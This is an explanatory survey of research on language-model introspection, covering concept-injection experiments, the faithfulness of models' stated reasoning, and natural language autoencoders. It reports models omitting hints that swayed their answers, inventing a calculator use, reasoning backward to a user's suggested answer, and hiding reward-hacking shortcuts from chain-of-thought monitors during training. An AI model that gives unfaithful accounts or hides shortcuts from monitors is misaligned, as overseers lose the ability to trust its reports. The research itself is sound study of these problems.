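Injection might have made the model hallucinate the word "bread" in the text, so that it was reporting something it seemed to have read. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models could do both far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept had therefore not replaced the text. Lindsey did not find this very surprising, because the later layers of a network already contain information more abstract than the words it reads. A model only has to draw on different information when asked about its thoughts than when asked to copy the text.

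Lindsey next tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to introspect. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the trial, injecting the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. The model now accepted "bread" as its own answer more often and made up a reason for having thought of it.

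Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer. So the model must have been comparing the forced answer with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say. This is good evidence that a self-report can depend on a past internal state. It also shows that researchers can cause a false report by falsifying that state. The effect was strongest for injections slightly past the middle of the network, while the first experiment worked best at a different depth, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

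Lindsey also tested whether a model can control its internal states. He asked models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for "aquariums". The match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums, but it usually stayed above normal even when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it did not affect the words the model wrote. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

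### A push towards "yes"

Models normally answer "no" when asked whether they detect an injected thought. If injection made them more likely to say "yes" to any question, they would appear to detect injections without doing so. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no" to. It did not answer "yes" more often.

Researchers working with open models, whose weights anyone can download, have had more trouble ruling out this explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an objection by Victor Godet, who found that injection pushed the model Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts.

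*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used control questions that were closer to the real one. Under injection at one setting, Qwen3-235B reported in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. For injections at many layers, it reported that the researcher had injected a *different* model as readily as it reported an injection in itself. At other layers it reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, and Lederman and Mahowald base their conclusions on those layers. An earlier version of the paper gave another interpretation of the control about a different model, and they now consider that analysis incomplete.

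Macar and colleagues looked for the bias inside Gemma 3-27B, using patterns for 500 words. If the model reports an injection only when the pattern happens to push it towards "yes", a single direction in the activations should explain which words it detects. They found the direction that runs from the average pattern for poorly detected words to the average for well-detected ones. When they replaced the well-detected words' component along this direction with that of poorly detected words, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept this component and exchanged everything else, the rate fell to 44.4%. If the single direction fully explained detection, the second exchange should have made no difference.

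They also took pairs of well-detected words and subtracted each word's pattern from the other's. The two differences point in exactly opposite directions, so if one pushes the model towards "yes", the other should push it towards "no". Yet in 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection whichever difference was injected. It seems to respond to unusual activations in several directions, in addition to any bias.

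The model might also claim to detect a thought because the injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept, and such a claim is the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

### Carriers and gates

To find out how the detection works, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for parts of a network. A transcoder breaks the network's computation into many small components called features, and researchers can often recognise what a feature responds to. The team identified two groups of features in Gemma.

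Features in the first group, called gates, promote the answer "No". The gates are active by default, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers returned 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

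The gates respond to features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. A carrier becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and abrupt changes of subject in informal writing. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers contributes only a little. When the researchers removed an injection's effect on all the carriers connected to one important gate, the gate's activity roughly doubled.

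The arrangement resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal, which a familiar name switches off. The carriers may explain how networks can detect injections even though they were never trained on any. A mechanism that tracks whether the text has become unusual would help a network predict words, and an injection could activate it.

The default "no" appears to come from post-training:

| Version of Gemma 3-27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
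|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Normal chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, the model answered "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers didn't show whether there was one. Macar and colleagues then examined OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The model became able to tell the two cases apart when the developers trained it on pairs of answers to prefer one answer in each pair to the other. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the preferred answers, it reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. The subject of the pairs made little difference, and nobody yet knows why comparing answers has this effect.

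The last row of the table gives the results after Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that controls refusals. Post-training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts, and they suspected that the model was therefore denying injections it had detected. Without the refusal direction, the model detected nearly six times as many injections but also raised some false alarms. About nine in ten of its reports would be right if half of all conversations contained an injection, but fewer than one in ten would be if only one conversation in a hundred did. Anyone using such reports to find tampering would have to weigh the extra detections against the time spent on false alarms.

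### Injections that the model denies

A model can also contain signs of an injection that it denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied this in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could detect the injection only from the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier words.

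By default, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a difference too small to notice by reading the model's answers. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined the network with the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48 of 64. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1-405B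 when those models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

The models may detect the injection and suppress that information, perhaps through gates like Gemma's, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested this. The effect of the prompt is also hard to interpret. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", a document of meaningless filler text gave the best accuracy, 84%. The model did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had retrained its weights as when they correctly described the injection. The informative document reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

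Injection may also bias the model towards answering "yes". It hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the increase on the question about injection. The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% therefore shows that a simple test can miss a signal, but it does not measure how well the model can introspect.

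### Guessing "apple"

The injection continues while the model answers, so the model is likely to name the injected concept even if it has not looked inside itself and recognised it. Lindsey accepted that naming the concept was unsurprising once the model had noticed that something was there. Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that the models detect an injection without any access to its content, and name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to say the word.

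One study tested 821 words on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1-405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model correctly named more than 14% of the injected concepts at any layer. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect related guesses, such as "mountain" for "volcanoes".

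Claude may have similar defaults. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions that a variant of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported a thought when there was none, most often "apple" or "elephant".

Lederman and Mahowald also found that they could change how often a model named the concept without changing how often it detected the injection by as much. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". They replaced this with the concept, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, but the detection rate did not rise by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the answer began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often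 when the injection was in the later layers.

The timing fits this explanation too. Qwen often reported an injection in its first word, and its wrong guesses came after about 12 words. With injections at layer 35, the right concept took about 43 words to appear. A model that had recognised the concept at the start could have named it sooner. Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern of a real detection followed by an invented description to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

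Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found evidence that a model can identify an injected concept. They gave their Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier in the conversation. With the most favourable prompt, they could read the right number from layer 62 in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Because the injection had already ended and the model had to answer with a number, a simple tendency to say the injected word cannot explain the result.

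Lederman and Mahowald reply that this only shows that the effects of an injection last, and that the model need not recognise them as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and say they do not claim that the model monitors its own states. Content-guessing therefore remains the better explanation of what the open models say. It does not explain the detection itself, which Lederman and Mahowald regard as real introspection.

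### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, an injection is the only thing that makes a trial unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting that something was odd, without identifying whether the cause was in the text or in its activations. Singh and colleagues separated these two causes by adding a "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

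At first the models could give only two answers, an injected thought or no interference. Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also frequently reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. This alone is weak evidence against them, because neither answer was right in those trials. Something had pushed the model towards a concept, so "injected thought" may have been the closer description.

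The researchers then added a third possible answer, that the interference had come through the text. Llama did little better than chance and chose the injection answer disproportionately often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two answers, but it also failed with three. So these models cannot reliably tell whether someone has changed their activations or just given them a strange instruction.

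Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanism in smaller models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They argue that a report of an internally caused change is introspective if it meets Lindsey's criteria, so they do not accept that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. Lindsey had suggested an anomaly detector as one of the simplest mechanisms that could explain his results.

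Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its own states without being able to tell where they came from, so failing the test with three answers does not prove that a model lacks introspection. Passing would not prove that it has introspection, since an alarm that recognised the typical marks of an injection could also pass. They seem right to conclude that Lindsey's experiment cannot establish introspection in Armstrong's sense. In practice, a developer who asks such a model whether anyone has tampered with it may get the same "yes" whether the network has been hacked or a user is just behaving oddly.

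### Locating the change

One way to avoid the bias towards "yes" is to ask where the change is. Zou and colleagues gave three models, with between 4 and 12 billion weights, a list of ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". Only its first word counted, so it could not use anything it had already written. The models found the right position in 44% to 66% of the trials, compared with 10% for a random guess among the positions. When there was no injection, they answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

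They traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers strongly influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. To show that the two groups have different functions, the researchers copied the first group's outputs from a trial with an injection at one word and the second group's outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the word from the second group's trial in about 38% to 40% of these trials and the word from the first group's trial in only 3% to 5%.

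The study also indicates that whatever detects injections in these models is more selective than Singh and colleagues' imaginary alarm, which responds only to the size of the activations. With random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns, the models located the change less often than chance. Concepts that the models located more accurately caused only slightly larger changes in the relevant signals in the middle-layer heads, but those changes were in directions to which the heads were more sensitive. Lindsey similarly had to make random patterns much stronger than concept patterns before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and it then noticed 9 in 100.

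Finding the position may still be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a pattern to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of initial training, before post-training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

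The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network. It found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control. A change to one sentence leaves traces in the activations for later words simply because of how a transformer passes information along. To report the position, the model must learn to use these traces, but it doesn't need any general ability to examine its own computation.

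The injections in this experiment were four times the typical size of the activations. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected the pattern a few layers later, so a poor score at one layer does not show that a model lacks the ability. Rubin and colleagues do not rule out introspection, but their result weakens the case that a model able to find an altered sentence can also explain how it reached an answer. Such explanations are the self-reports people would find most useful.

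### Open models and closed ones

On 4 December 2026, Shiller published the results of repeating the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how accurate answers relate to the denials that models give because they see themselves as AI systems without mental states, and measured how much of the evidence other hypotheses could explain without introspection. Shiller thinks we should not assume that training produces introspection, though someone who already expects it to might take whatever these hypotheses leave unexplained as confirmation. Without that assumption, he concludes, the other hypotheses generally weaken the case for introspection but do not settle the matter.

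Shiller also points out that outsiders cannot test the models most likely to be capable of introspection. Only Anthropic, for example, can add a pattern to Claude's activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 clearly did better than the other Claude models in Lindsey's main experiment, so the strongest closed models might have an ability that open models lack. Lindsey ran his tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they do not cover that model or any later ones.

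Results from open models still bear on the claims about Claude. Singh and colleagues note that, by Lindsey's standard, Llama 3.1-70B would have considerably stronger introspection than the Claude models he tested. Yet it could not tell an injection from a strange prompt. If an open model can produce the same results without introspection, the results alone do not show that Claude produces them by introspection. Shiller concludes that researchers with access to the closed models must now show that those models are different. Outsiders can at least suggest controls. Lindsey added one to a revised version of his paper and credits Shiller with inspiring it. The test with three possible answers would be an obvious one for Anthropic to run on Claude.

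## When a language model explains an answer, does it report how it reached it?

People often ask a chatbot why it gave a certain answer, as doctors asked MYCIN by typing WHY. MYCIN could reply from a record of the rules it was applying. A language model keeps no such record, and it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may still be accurate, and in a few cases researchers have compared it with what the network did.

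### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

Its activations showed a different method, which used two paths at the same time. One path estimated the size of the result by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, so the sum had to end in 5. The network combined the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

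To trace these paths, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, the same kind of substitute network that Macar and colleagues used on Gemma. To find out what each feature did in arithmetic, they gave Claude 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which sums activated each feature. On these plots, a feature for numbers ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and one for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature promoted later features and the final answer, removed the weak links, and grouped features with similar roles. This left a diagram of the steps from "36+59" to "95".

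The diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues test such hypotheses by suppressing or exchanging features in Claude itself. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when Claude completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so Claude can find the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature evidently does part of the addition.

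The method gave the team a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the network did. They found the same features behind "95" in the conversation where Claude went on to explain itself, so they were comparing the explanation with the process that produced that answer. But they did not trace the explanation itself and only inferred where it came from. They think Claude learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. This is plausible, since most written explanations of addition describe carrying.

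Claude's explanation is a sound justification, because anyone can check that 6 and 9 make 15 and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9, and these steps prove that the sum is 95. But it is mostly false as a report of how the network reached the answer. The network did use a memorised result for 6 plus 9, but it did not carry the 1 or add the tens as a separate step. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sum, but it could mislead someone who wants to know when Claude will go wrong. A pupil who forgets to carry makes mistakes only on sums that need carrying, while a network with a poor estimate could be out by ten on any sum.

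Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, much as a person might picture the months in a circle to find the one six months after August. The schoolbook explanation would misdescribe that method too.

### Planted hints

Tracing takes a lot of work, and outsiders cannot do it on a closed model. An easier test needs only the model's text. The researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, and sees whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

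As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing one answer to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention the biases, much as Nisbett and Wilson's customers did not mention the position of the stockings.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

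Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. Five hints were text, while the sixth only changed the order of the options and seldom worked. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five textual hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size.

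Young also measured acknowledgement in a second way, by searching the reasoning for keywords and giving whatever contained none to a panel of three other models:

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
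| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. Almost all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an expert's view and then present the same answer as the result of its own calculation. Whether that explanation is faithful depends on how much one expects the model to disclose.

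Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The difference in scores does not show that reasoning models became twice as candid in a year.

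The test may also count some faithful explanations as unfaithful. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer to a hard question it is unsure about, so adding a hint might change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. The model would then have nothing to acknowledge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects, more fundamentally, that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe the others correctly. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model that has used a helpful hint then works through the puzzle and reports only that work.

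This objection weakens the claim that a model's reasoning is made up whenever it omits a hint. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the answer would have been different without the professor's hint, because the explanation omits the influence they are asking about.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Claude gave its account of carrying the one after it had answered 95, so the account cannot have helped produce the answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, and every later word can depend on that reasoning. The reasoning may therefore be part of the process as well as a description of it, like a person's working on paper. But writing it first does not guarantee this, because the network may have reached an answer before it wrote anything.

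One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer is to edit the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then had the model finish. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning did not produce it. They found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

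A model can rely on its written reasoning for an answer and still misreport how it produced that reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and its activations showed that it did compute the square root of 64, as it had written. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation, so it seems to have guessed.

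The third example used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude would next have to multiply the cosine by 5, so the network worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new number. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion led to some second-guessing but did not change the result.

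An editing test would probably miss the problem in the third example, because it checks the link from the reasoning to the answer, and the final 4 does follow from the written 0.8. A planted hint exposes the problem because it tests the link from the prompt to the reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues developed a method that guarantees that the stated reasoning produces the answer. The model translates a question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. Like MYCIN's rules, the program is a true record of how the software reached the answer. But it doesn't show why the model wrote that program, and many questions can't be translated into programs.

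Many users see only the final reply, which is less likely than the reasoning to reveal what influenced the answer. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final reply about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in the reply. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a single-letter reply can't include an acknowledgement, so the gap may partly result from models following that instruction.

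### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The reasoning does not have to be complete for this purpose. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that it can remain very informative as long as what a model writes correlates with what it does. Training can weaken that correlation.

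Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety report that Google published in October with its model Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

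Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often in the first run. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

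A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if training doesn't reward or penalize it directly. Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for right answers. The models learned to exploit hints to get the reward, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing out the steps, which improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes to their architecture. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with later training and with the use of text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their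 written reasoning. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The addition example shows that a model can have an ability without being able to describe how it works, but not that models can never describe the causes of their answers. The best evidence that they sometimes can is the experiment with random decision weights, in which the true causes were known in advance.

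Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed in five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. A character chose the option with the higher total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives quiet a weight of 80 and high ceilings a weight of −60, and two flats are otherwise equal. A flat that scores 0.5 for quiet and 1 for ceiling height gets 40 − 60 = −20. One that scores 0.2 and 0 gets 16, so Macbeth takes the noisier flat with the low ceiling.

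The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices by each model to calculate the weights it had actually learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute, not the choice itself.

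The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the same models without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats could not explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report accurately on half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of weights they already used in other decisions without having been taught them, which makes it harder to argue that the models had only learned the format of a correct report.

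A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a single reported weight could be far off. The models also chose on behalf of characters, so one could argue that they had learned a fact about Macbeth rather than about themselves. Their reports of the weights they already had also improved, which partly answers this objection but doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' point that a model may be recalling stored facts about itself. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected.

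### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* examines the inside of models to test whether accurate reports of this kind come from the same place as the choices. Its experiments use the same task with Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion weights in the main version. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the characters' choices but never on reports.

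The model learned to choose long before it could report:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers thus had two versions of a model that behaved similarly but differed greatly in how well they described their behaviour. By removing the adapter layer by layer, they found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting information into words to use it.

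Two experiments on a smaller Qwen model with 40 layers support this idea. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the model's reports much more accurate than training all 40. Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated to the model's choices or tended to contradict them.

The next experiment tested whether the choice and the report use the same parts of the network. The researchers taught new characters to both versions of the 32-billion-weight model, using a second, smaller adapter for each character. They selected 32 pairs of adapters in which both members made the right choices, but only the one built on the later version described those choices accurately. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choice and to the report, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks rely on the parts in the same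 proportions.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both the choice and the report. In the others, it contributed most to the report, but layer 49 contributed most to the choice.

These figures are estimates, so the researchers also tested the adapters directly by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task they reproduced. Adapters that gave inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to reproduce the same share of the effect.

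This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's report about a decision can share a cause with the decision. It also suggests a way to test reports that nobody can check against behaviour, because the comparison can be made without understanding what the report means. But a shared cause does not show that the model represents its own state. One stored preference could produce both Macbeth's choice and the description of it, just as a constant push towards "risky" could affect both a model's gamble and the word it uses to describe itself.

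The method also cannot establish that an individual model's reports are accurate. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, and when the researchers compared 100 characters within a single model, similarity correlated only 0.20 with the accuracy of the reports. The preferences were also ones the researchers had implanted, and they were unusually simple, consisting of five numbers and a sum. In a second family of models, Google's Gemma 4, accurate reports were again associated with earlier storage, but they did not emerge late in training as they had in Qwen3.

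Some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. The researchers suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", models whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe. If so, comparing a model's reports with its choices would not reveal the problem, and the reports could become false if something changed the choices without changing whatever produced the reports.

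## Can a model's internal states be put into words that others can check?

A model's explanation of itself may not come from the process it describes. Instead of asking the model, researchers can translate its activations into English with a separate tool. Anthropic published such a tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a few passages of English.

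### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make two copies of the model they want to read, such as Claude Opus 4.6. One copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, which the researchers insert where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a list of numbers as its guess at the original activation.

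If h is the activation and ĥ is the guess, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to the originals. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes the descriptions that led to small errors more likely. The researchers score the pair by comparing its average error with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

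score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense at first when given an activation from a middle layer in place of a word, because they were never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 short texts and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. The descriptions therefore start out as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and the team acknowledges that this introduces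 biases they have not studied carefully.

### Why a false description can still work

The training rewards any description that leads the reconstructor to the right activation, whether or not it is true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style have prevented this so far. To check for a subtler private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

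A readable description may still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. Similarly, "the man with the champagne" can direct a listener to the right guest even if his glass contains water. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, cites an experiment in which researchers started a translator with implausible claims. It reached nearly the same score as a normal translator, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

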